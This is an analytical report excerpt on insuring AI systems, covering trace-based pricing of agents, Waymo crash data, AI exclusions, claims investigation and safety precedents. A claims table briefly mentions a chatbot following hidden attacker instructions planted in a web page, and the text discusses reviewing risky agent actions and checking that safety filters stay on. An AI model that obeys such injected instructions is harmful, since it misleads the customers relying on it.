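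Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a stronger incentive than ordinary auditors to assess accurately, because they lose money when an assessment is wrong. This is a good argument about whichever company pays the claims. Kvist describes "leading insurers" as providing the cover, which suggests that much of the loss would fall on them rather than on AIUC. Those insurers could protect themselves by repeating a sample of the tests.

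### Driverless cars have miles and claims to count

An insurer of driverless cars can count both the miles driven and the liability claims that result. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo (2024) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would be expected to cause 78 and 26 over the same distance, which makes the reductions 88% and 92%. Compared with human drivers of recent cars, many of which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

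This is almost exactly the data the pricing formula needs, because a mile is a natural unit of exposure and a liability claim is what the insurer pays for. But two injury claims are so few that, allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact.

Later figures cover more miles but count crashes instead of claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. An insurer that applied the overall 68% reduction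 to San Francisco would charge about half of what the local figure justifies.

Waymo's own count is larger still. In September 2026 it reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the distance driven at 271 million miles and notes that the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

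Some insurers still want more evidence. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of US insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. Their caution is reasonable, since a car that crashes less often may cost more to repair each time.

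The tax chatbot's insurer is in a much weaker position. One conversation may be about a filing date and another about a large inheritance, so conversations are a poorer unit for measuring risk than miles. People usually notice a crash at once, but a chatbot's wrong answer may go unnoticed until an inspection years later.

### Pricing an agent from its traces

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing AI agents by a more precise unit, each task an agent performs for a particular customer. The method, called trace-economic underwriting, uses the task's trace to set the price because the same action can cause very different losses. For example, deleting a database is harmless in a test environment but ruinous if a bank depends on it.

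Software first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent caused it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. (This assumption is debatable, because reading someone's medical file without permission can itself lead to a claim.) The trace's overall score combines the average action with the riskiest ones. Fixed rules convert this score, together with facts about the customer, into the probability and size of a loss. The insurer's expected payment is:

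L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a multiplier that lowers the payment to account for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays), C is the limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, with a deductible of $5,000, a limit of $30,000, v of 0.9 and ρ of 10%. After the deductible, $45,000 remains. The limit reduces this to $30,000, so the expected payment is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $30,000 = $486.

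Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. The average pricing error was $17,700 per task with one flat price per product and $569 with the full method. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

The result overstates the improvement. The rules that calculated the "true" losses use the same information as the price, so the two should agree closely. The $569 figure also relies on the trace of the task being priced, but an insurer has to quote an annual premium before the agent does the work, so it would have to use earlier traces.

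The score was a much weaker guide to risk on real traces. In a sample of 5,000 traces from coding agents, it ranked the riskier of two traces higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network was right about 68% of the time, but Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because an insurer can explain it when refusing a customer's claim.

They also applied their rules to 1,000 real coding traces and simulated a control that sends an action for review when the expected saving exceeds the cost. The control reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% and sent 18.8% of tasks for review. A panel of AI reviewers reduced losses by the same amount but had to review 51.3% of tasks. Accurate pricing without such a control left the worst losses unchanged, since a premium only determines who pays for them.

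The behaviour in these traces was real, but the dollar losses came from the rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues take as support for the rules but not for the amounts. They had no insurers' claims data and present the results as a comparison of policies, not as rates an insurer could charge. They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because only such agents produce comparable traces. The method would therefore cover the tax chatbot but not a general assistant that can do anything on an employee's computer.

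### Monitoring during the policy

A premium may become wrong within months if use of the system changes. If the tax chatbot becomes popular and handles two million conversations a year, the expected loss doubles, and the same formula gives a premium of $320,000. An insurer that set the price by company revenue might not notice the increase in risk.

In AIUC's analysis, Trout and colleagues report that an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period, although the total rose. They warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions, but the difference in growth is a good reason to measure usage directly.

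For now, they recommend repeating the tests every quarter and the full audit every year. A company that fails would get time to fix the fault before a second round. If it didn't fix it, it would face a higher premium or lose its cover. Later, insurers could get data straight from cloud companies and foundation model developers, much as some vehicle insurers use devices that record driving. The data could include the number of requests, the model version, whether safety filters are on and how often they block something, and whether the agent really pauses for human approval.

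Summaries of the topics customers raise with the chatbot would also be useful, because if customers start asking which shares to buy, the company is giving investment advice that the underwriter never priced. A change of model version matters even more, because the old test results no longer describe the system in use. A sensible policy would therefore require new tests right after a major update rather than in the next quarter.

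An insurer can learn a good deal from counts and settings, which reveal far less about customers than their conversations do. Full agent traces are more sensitive, and the insurer's copy could leak. The insurer may also stop receiving data if the policyholder changes supplier or starts running a model on its own computers. Monitoring helps only if the contract sets out what the insurer may do about problems it sees, such as a filter that someone has switched off.

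### Investigating a claim

A customer now demands $3,000 from the tax company. The chatbot had said a deduction was available, but the tax office rejected it and the customer had to pay a penalty. The insurer's claims adjuster, who investigates claims and decides what the policy covers, has to find out why the chatbot gave that answer.

The reason matters because the policy covers losses caused by the tax company's own mistakes but excludes those caused by a fault in the foundation model. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion because of the accumulation risk. With a detailed log, the adjuster might find any of the following.

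| Evidence in the log | Likely source of the error | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot retrieved last year's tax rules and repeated them correctly | The deployer, which had not updated its documents | Yes |
| The chatbot retrieved the current rules, but its answer contradicted them | The foundation model | No |
| The company's instructions told the chatbot never to express doubt, and it guessed | Both | Disputed |
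| A web page that the chatbot read contained hidden instructions from an attacker | Someone outside both companies | Depends on the wording |

The adjuster can check the explanation by putting the same question to the foundation model without the company's instructions and documents. The answers vary, so the adjuster has to repeat the test many times. If the bare model makes the mistake in 40 of 50 attempts, the foundation model is probably the cause. If it makes the mistake only once in 50 attempts, but 40 times with the company's instructions added, the instructions are probably the cause. The test requires the exact version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then, as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents. Any outside web page that the chatbot read may also have changed, so the log has to include the text it read.

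If the log contains only the question and the answer, the adjuster can't tell whether an outdated document or a faulty model caused the wrong answer. Insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so this one would probably have to pay even if the foundation model was at fault. A policy could shift the burden of proof to the tax company, but the company might then lose cover for its own mistakes if it couldn't prove it had made them. Trout and colleagues call such an exclusion effectively unenforceable unless the insurer requires suitable logs from the start.

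The exclusion also gives the tax company a reason to keep less detailed logs. The policy pays if the fault was the company's own but not if it was in the foundation model, and a detailed log could show that it was in the model. The insurer therefore has good reason to specify in the policy what the log must contain and to check during the year that the company is recording it.

A forensic investigation of a single $3,000 claim could easily cost more than the payment. Investigating makes more sense when many claims may share a cause, and whether they do can also change the amount due. Suppose all 40 of the year's claims, at $3,000 each, arose from one outdated document, and the policy has a deductible of $5,000 per event. The insurer pays nothing if each claim counts as a separate event, but $115,000 if the document counts as the event.

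## Which AI losses are covered, excluded or left unclear

The adjuster in the tax example was working from a policy written for the chatbot, but few companies have one. Most rely on ordinary business insurance that doesn't mention AI, so they can't be sure it would pay for a chatbot's mistake. This possible cover is called silent cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Gregory Allen's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and that nobody has priced it.

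### One false answer under four policies

Suppose the chatbot tells 400 customers about a deduction that doesn't exist. Each pays $3,000 in penalties, and together they sue the company for $1.2 million. The company has four ordinary policies, and each insurer has some reason to refuse the claim.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Why it might pay | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
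| General liability | Injury, property damage, and a few other wrongs such as defamation | Little in its favour here | The customers lost only money |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in the service the company sells | Answering tax questions is part of the service | The policy describes the service as software, not tax advice |
| Cyber | Break-ins and data breaches | An attacker may have planted the false answer | Nobody broke in, and the model was simply wrong |
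| Directors and officers | Claims about how managers run the company | The directors approved an untested chatbot | The customers are complaining about a service, not about management |

The professional policy is the most likely to cover the company, but the law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that some insurers now decline to cover AI output under such policies. They may do this by narrowing a definition, which the company might not notice until it makes a claim.

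A cyber policy is a worse fit. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's client alert, warns that such a policy may cover a break-in but not an answer the model invented. If an attacker had hidden the false rule in a web page that the chatbot read, the company could argue that this was "unauthorized access". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats that question as unsettled.

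The result also depends on who sues and what they allege. If shareholders sue because the directors called the chatbot reliable, the directors' policy is the obvious one to claim on. If the chatbot falsely calls a local accountant a fraudster, the accountant's defamation claim belongs under general liability. Fenwick calls this "classification risk" and says a company can have several policies that each cover only part of an AI loss.

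### The nearest court ruling

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, as saying in July that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret AI exclusions. The nearest ruling on silent cover concerns social media. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of harming children by designing Facebook and Instagram to keep them online. On 27 February 2026, in *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram*, the Delaware Superior Court decided that Meta's general liability insurers did not have to pay for its defence. Such policies cover an "occurrence", meaning an accident, and the court found no accident in the allegations, according to Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend*.

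Companies deploy chatbots deliberately too, and Shumaker expects insurers to argue that the resulting harm is therefore not an accident. The argument seems weaker when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, because the tax company wanted its chatbot to be right, whereas Meta's accusers say it meant to hold children's attention. In *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, Barnes & Thornburg questions the ruling even for Meta, asking why courts should treat deliberate design differently for software than for any other product. The firm adds that the court did not decide whether the insurers must pay if Meta loses. But the duty to pay is usually narrower than the duty to defend, so Meta has little reason for optimism.

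An earlier Delaware case is closer to the tax customers' position. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that in 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the insurer Chubb did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties. The counties wanted to recover their costs from the opioid epidemic, and the court held that the policy did not cover purely economic losses.

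### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording on which most US general liability policies build. In January 2026 it introduced three optional endorsements, which are clauses that an insurer can attach to a policy:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some privacy claims.
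- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form that covers finished products and completed work.

Each applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code.

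These endorsements would hardly affect the tax customers, because general liability probably wouldn't cover their purely financial loss anyway. But if a pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, CG 40 47 would give the insurer grounds to refuse the injured patient's claim, while CG 40 48 would not.

The definition doesn't clearly include systems that only sort or score things. Lyons warns that a badly adjusted vision system on a production line could pass thousands of defective products. A system that only labels products good or bad doesn't obviously create content, but an insurer could argue that the label is a "response".

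"Arising out of" is even harder to interpret, because AI need not be the main cause of the harm. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. The connection would be clear if the AI miscalculated the steel that a balcony needed and the balcony fell, but the exclusion should not apply if the AI only worded the invoice. Many disputes are likely to fall between these cases, such as when an engineer checked and approved the AI's figure.

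Policyholders have some good arguments against AI exclusions, which Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* sets out from their side. Courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If a lawsuit combines allegations about AI with others that the policy might cover, the insurer generally has to defend the whole case. Courts also resist reading an exclusion so broadly that it takes away the cover the customer paid for, and this argument should get stronger as companies use AI in more of their work. A company may also have cover under an older policy if the harm occurred while that policy was in force. Insurers thought they needed to add an exclusion in 2026, which suggests that their 2023 wording didn't already contain one.

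### Berkley's broader exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an AI exclusion for its directors', professional and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover people who manage money for others, such as a pension plan's trustees. The exclusion therefore applies to the kind of policy the tax company was relying on. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text, which excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whether by the policyholder or anyone else.

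Berkley's exclusion covers generative AI and any other machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, but the Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. The exclusion has no such limit, so read literally it could apply to a spam filter.

It also lists specific situations. One is a promise "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot", which describes Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada almost exactly. Another is failing to notice that someone else's message came from an AI, as when an employee believes a faked call from the boss. The list also includes inadequate staff training about AI and a company's statements to investors about its use of AI.

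CSIS objects to the word "alleged" because the defendant could lose its insurance coverage if the claimant's lawyer merely mentioned AI in the complaint. Since the claimant wants the defendant to be able to pay, a sensible lawyer would usually try to describe the harm without mentioning AI. The public record of the case would then contain less information about what went wrong.

### Filings, approvals and use

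Press reports sometimes mix up how many AI exclusions insurers have filed with state regulators, what share regulators have approved, and how many policies contain one.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and Washington, DC, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Almost all concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) gives a much smaller number of insurers, more than 60 groups, which would average fewer than 68 records each if the two counts cover the same filings.

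Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

There is no good figure for use. A filing "in force" allows an insurer to attach the exclusion in that state, but the insurer may attach it to every policy or to none. AIG, for example, has filed an exclusion and says that it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The title of Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore goes further than the evidence in the article, which is the same count of 2,369 filing records. (CGL stands for commercial general liability.)

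More exclusions may follow. CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting wording for AI agents.

### A map of what insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues tried to show the whole market in one grid of 55 threats and 26 insurance items. The threats included invented answers, deepfake fraud and hidden instructions to an agent. Fourteen of the insurance items were AI products or endorsements, six were ordinary types of policy, and six were exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public documents, using language models to help find sources, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

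| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The figure from Leung and colleagues does not show that insurance covers half of AI risk, because the coders counted a threat as covered if a product's public description named it, even though the contract might exclude it. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figure an upper bound. They had no data on claims paid. The grid also gives a start-up's product the same weight as a type of policy that thousands of companies hold, so the result depends on which products they listed.

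The paper understates exclusions. It marks the ISO endorsements as excluding only 3 of the 55 threats because it counts only those the public wording directly names, and it says the real effect is probably wider. It marks 39 of the threats as excluded under Berkley's exclusion.

The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, produced a grid in 2025 that shows much less cover. The grid, which CSIS reproduces, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. The two grids conflict less than they appear to, because the Geneva Association left out most of the specialist products that supply the cover in the other grid. Many of its 90 exclusions are also probably combinations that no buyer would expect to be covered, such as a discrimination claim under a cyber policy.

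Specialist AI insurance doesn't closely match the harm that occurs. Leung and colleagues cite their companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, for which the study found no incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may cause losses that never become public, so the comparison doesn't prove that insurers have chosen badly.

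### What a company can buy

Affirmative cover, meaning insurance that expressly includes AI losses, differs mainly in what has to happen before it pays.

| What it pays for | Example | Limit, where published |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below an agreed level | Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018 | – |
| Liability for wrong or harmful output | Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London | $25 million |
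| Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Testudo, since January 2026 | – |
| Errors by AI agents | AIUC | $50 million |
| Legal defence in intellectual property disputes | Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | – |
| Responding to a deepfake | Coalition | – |

The details come from CSIS and Leung and colleagues, neither of which gives a price for any of these products.

Munich Re's aiSure insures an AI seller's promise to its customers that a system will perform at a certain level. If a mortgage-screening tool is supposed to be 95% accurate but is only 90% accurate, the lender can be paid without proving that anyone was careless. But the promise is made to the lender, so a family that the tool wrongly rejected would normally get nothing. If the family sued, the company it sued would need liability insurance, such as Armilla's, to cover the claim.

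Buyers can also misjudge what the other products cover. Coalition's deepfake endorsement pays for the response to a fake video, but the wording of the victim's crime policy determines whether any stolen money is insured. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake fraud in 2024. AXA XL, a large insurer, has offered a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy since October 2024. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not the far larger number that use a service such as ChatGPT.

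Insurance limits are low relative to the losses the largest developers can face. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, from its own funds to settle with authors over copyright.

### What exclusions do to accountability

One argument for exclusions is that silent cover creates a hidden subsidy between policyholders. If two firms pay the same premium and only one lets a chatbot advise its customers, the other helps pay for the chatbot's mistakes. An exclusion makes the firm with the chatbot bear its own losses or buy cover at a price that reflects them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests that companies left to insure themselves may come to favour stronger safety standards as a way to stop self-insuring.

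Excluding AI losses is also bad for safety, because it removes the insurer's interest in preventing them. The research institute LawAI points out that once an insurer has sold a policy, it benefits directly from any further reduction in risk, so it has a reason to encourage precautions and monitor the customer.

Broad exclusions may also discourage record keeping, as the foundation model exclusion did for the tax company. The contractor could lose its insurance coverage if a log showed that AI calculated the steel for the fallen balcony.

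Allen's main objection in the CSIS paper is economic. Customers often refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier, so for many businesses an activity that nobody will insure is in effect prohibited. Allen fears that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI in the United States, and contrasts them with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other technologies. The paper makes four proposals:

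- NIST would run a database of AI incidents, much like the one that Trout and colleagues recommend.
- State and federal officials would agree on how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or is silent.
- Congress would prepare government support for catastrophic losses, above a layer that the industry pays for.
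- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, as Connecticut plans to do in its pilot.

Requiring insurers to declare whether each policy covers or excludes AI losses is the most direct remedy for silent cover. From 2019, Lloyd's required its insurers to do this for cyber losses. Allen accepts that a similar rule for AI would produce some new exclusions, but a company that knows about a gap in its cover can try to fill it before an accident. The proposal for licensed verifiers deserves more caution, because the nonprofit Fathom both developed the idea and paid for the research.

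It is unclear whether exclusions are slowing AI adoption. In a survey that Rosanes cites, the share of contractors reporting a measurable effect of AI on their business rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while insurers were filing exclusions for contractors' policies. This is evidence against an immediate chilling effect, but many of those contractors may not have had an exclusion in their policy yet, or known about it. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

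An AI exclusion can leave injured customers with little compensation. Suppose a small tax company has $100,000 in assets and pays $6,000 a year for its foundation model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers' terms are comparable. If 400 of the tax company's customers lose $3,000 each and win a $1.2 million judgment, but its insurer excludes AI, its assets and any recovery from the developer would provide at most $106,000, or $265 per customer. A professional policy with a $1 million limit and no AI exclusion would have paid most of the claim. The customers could try suing the developer directly, since they never agreed to its terms, but they would have to show that it owed them a duty and that the fault lay in its model.

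The subsidy argument has limits because the same firm can't lose more than the $100,000 it has, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing a loss of $1.2 million. Excluding AI from its policy would make it somewhat more careful but leave its customers to bear most of the loss, which is the main argument for making cover compulsory.

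## Whether insurance makes the insured safer

An insurance payout would have helped the tax company's customers, but a correct answer from the chatbot would have helped them more. Whether insurance helps prevent such mistakes depends largely on how much the insurer knows about the insured company's precautions and whether the premium reflects them.

### One safeguard under three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to issue refunds. Each year there is a 10% chance of a fault that costs other people $2 million, so the expected loss is $200,000. A second program that checks every refund would cost $50,000 a year and lower the chance to 6%. The check would prevent $80,000 of expected loss, so it is worth $30,000 more than it costs. Assume the company is liable for all the damage and can afford to pay, and leave aside the insurer's expenses.

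| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 | $50,000 + $120,000 = $170,000 | Yes |
| Flat premium | $200,000 | $50,000 + $200,000 = $250,000 | No |
| Premium that falls with the safeguard | $200,000 | $50,000 + $120,000 = $170,000 | Yes |

Under the flat premium, the company would spend $50,000 to save its insurer $80,000. This is moral hazard, which doesn't require anyone to be reckless. It can also hurt the insurer. If the insurer charged $120,000 because the company promised to run the safeguard, and the company then switched it off, the insurer would lose an average of $80,000 a year.

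A discount would persuade the company to use the safeguard only if it exceeded $50,000, a quarter of the premium, so 20% would not be enough. The insurer could instead refuse to cover the agent without the safeguard, provided it can check that the safeguard is running.

Even a perfectly priced premium only restores the incentive the company had without insurance. Insurance makes the company safer than that only if it corrects some other weakness in the company's incentives. Suppose the company has only $500,000 in assets. Without the safeguard, it faces a 10% chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $50,000. With the safeguard, it pays $50,000 and faces a 6% chance of losing the remaining $450,000, for a total expected cost of $77,000, so it will go without. Full insurance at a price that reflects precautions would make the safeguard worth buying, but the company has no financial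 reason to pay $200,000 for cover against a risk that costs it $50,000. A customer or the law would have to require it to buy the insurance.

Insurance makes the insured safer when insurers' efforts to reduce losses more than make up for the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "net regulatory effect". The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are optimistic about how often it happens. In an article condensed as the Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation*, they argue that regulating behaviour takes information and motivation. Government regulators, they say, generally have no advantage in information and are not paid for performance, whereas insurers lose money when they misjudge a customer.

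### Anaesthesia

By the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up about 3% of insured doctors in the US but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries. Their professional body, the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), set up the Closed Claims Project, the pool of malpractice data mentioned earlier. Posner (2001), in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*, explains the expectation that premiums would fall if injuries did.

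Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and they consider the project a major cause. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%, although this could be partly because patients brought more claims for minor injuries.

Insurers gave discounts, typically of 15% to 25%, to doctors who followed the new practices. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes an agreement in Massachusetts between the anaesthetists' society and a state-controlled insurer, which the state's insurance commissioner approved in 1987. Doctors who joined agreed to follow the ASA's monitoring standards and, where appropriate, to use a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In return they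 got 15% or 20% off, depending on the type of policy. By July 1990, a participant paid about $13,800 for cover that had a list price of $24,268 before July 1988.

From 1975 until the programme began, the insurer received an average of six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, none involving participating doctors. In the next 26 months it received two, whereas at the old rate it would have received 13 to 17.

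These figures are encouraging, but the numbers are small, some claims may have arrived later, and Turpin worked for the ASA. The most careful doctors may also have been the first to join. Trout cites a study that found a similar pattern among US drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, but they also became 30% safer after signing up. A discount can therefore both attract careful customers and make them more careful, and the Massachusetts figures don't separate the two effects.

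One insurer in Colorado published safety guidelines but did not require doctors to follow them or offer a discount to those who did. Claims against anaesthetists fell there too, and the insurer credited its guidelines. If it was right, advice was enough to reduce claims without a discount.

The monitors themselves may explain much of the improvement. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers of closed claims judged, with hindsight, that the two devices together could have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents. Randomised trials give weaker support. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which oximeters reduced the incidence of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Such deaths are so rare that the trials were too small to show whether oximeters prevent them.

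Deaths related to anaesthesia also seem to have fallen about tenfold in France between 1978–82 and 1999, although the Closed Claims Project was American. French doctors could have learned from its findings, but the similar fall makes it hard to give US insurers most of the credit. The insurers probably sped up the adoption of good equipment by paying doctors to use it. They also had an unusually simple precaution to reward, since checking whether a doctor uses an oximeter is much easier than checking whether an AI agent has adequate human oversight.

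### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators realised that they had large uninsured risks to their own property. They formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs peer inspections and an accreditation programme and pools data on incidents. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, supported INPO by charging lower premiums to operators that did well. The policyholders pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants.

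*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that serious incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten while plants have produced more energy. Insurers have also kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests that they have become more confident in their assessments.

A separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers operators' liability to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with INPO's own safety index. A 1981 analysis of early premiums suggests that nuclear insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later accident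 data showed that the insurers' figure was closer.

This is good evidence that an insurer can measure care at a nuclear plant, but weaker evidence that insurance caused the improvement. The federal regulator was inspecting plants at the same time, and operators were gaining experience. They also knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry. A national fall in incidents can't show how much each factor contributed.

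The timing also suggests that insurance was not enough. A 1957 law required operators to carry liability insurance, but they didn't create an effective body to police themselves until 22 years later. Trout notes that creating it took a major accident and premiums they had to pay in advance. The precedent therefore supports combining a mutual insurer, peer inspection and a strong regulator, in an industry whose operators had just been badly frightened.

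### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI because it also covers software that changes quickly, but its record is less encouraging. The case for it rests largely on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, the industry's ratio was 32.4%, down from earlier years.

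The differences between insurers were also fairly modest. Among those writing the largest and most complex cyber policies, only about the worst 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Even the worst ratios rarely exceeded about 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. Trout concludes that insurers were pricing the risk well overall, though on the same paper's scale, a ratio below 40% suggests they were charging too much.

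A loss ratio measures how well the insurer is doing, which may have little to do with how safe its customers are. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims has a ratio of 60%. If it doubles its prices and keeps all its customers, the ratio falls to 30% even if the insurer hasn't prevented any attacks. An insurer with a better ratio than its competitors may likewise have chosen safer customers or written more exclusions into its policies.

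Prices did rise steeply after a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers failed to anticipate the surge and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. That can be only part of the explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so it began before employees were sent home.

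They find that insurers' attempts to improve security were largely ineffective. The standard assessment is a long questionnaire, which often misses the technical details that matter. A company can truthfully write that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, even if one important system lacks it. Because insurers can't measure security well, most set premiums by revenue or industry. A careful company then pays the same as a careless one of its size, as under the flat premium in the refund example.

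Many insurers require particular controls, such as encryption and firewalls, but they often lack good evidence about which controls work. Their claims files don't always record which ones a customer had in place when an attack occurred.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and get data from cloud companies, and they agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. These practices are a real advance on the annual questionnaire, and they show that insurers can get customers to adopt precautions. But a fall in successful attacks among those customers, compared with similar uninsured companies, would be better evidence that they are safer.

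### What the sceptics say

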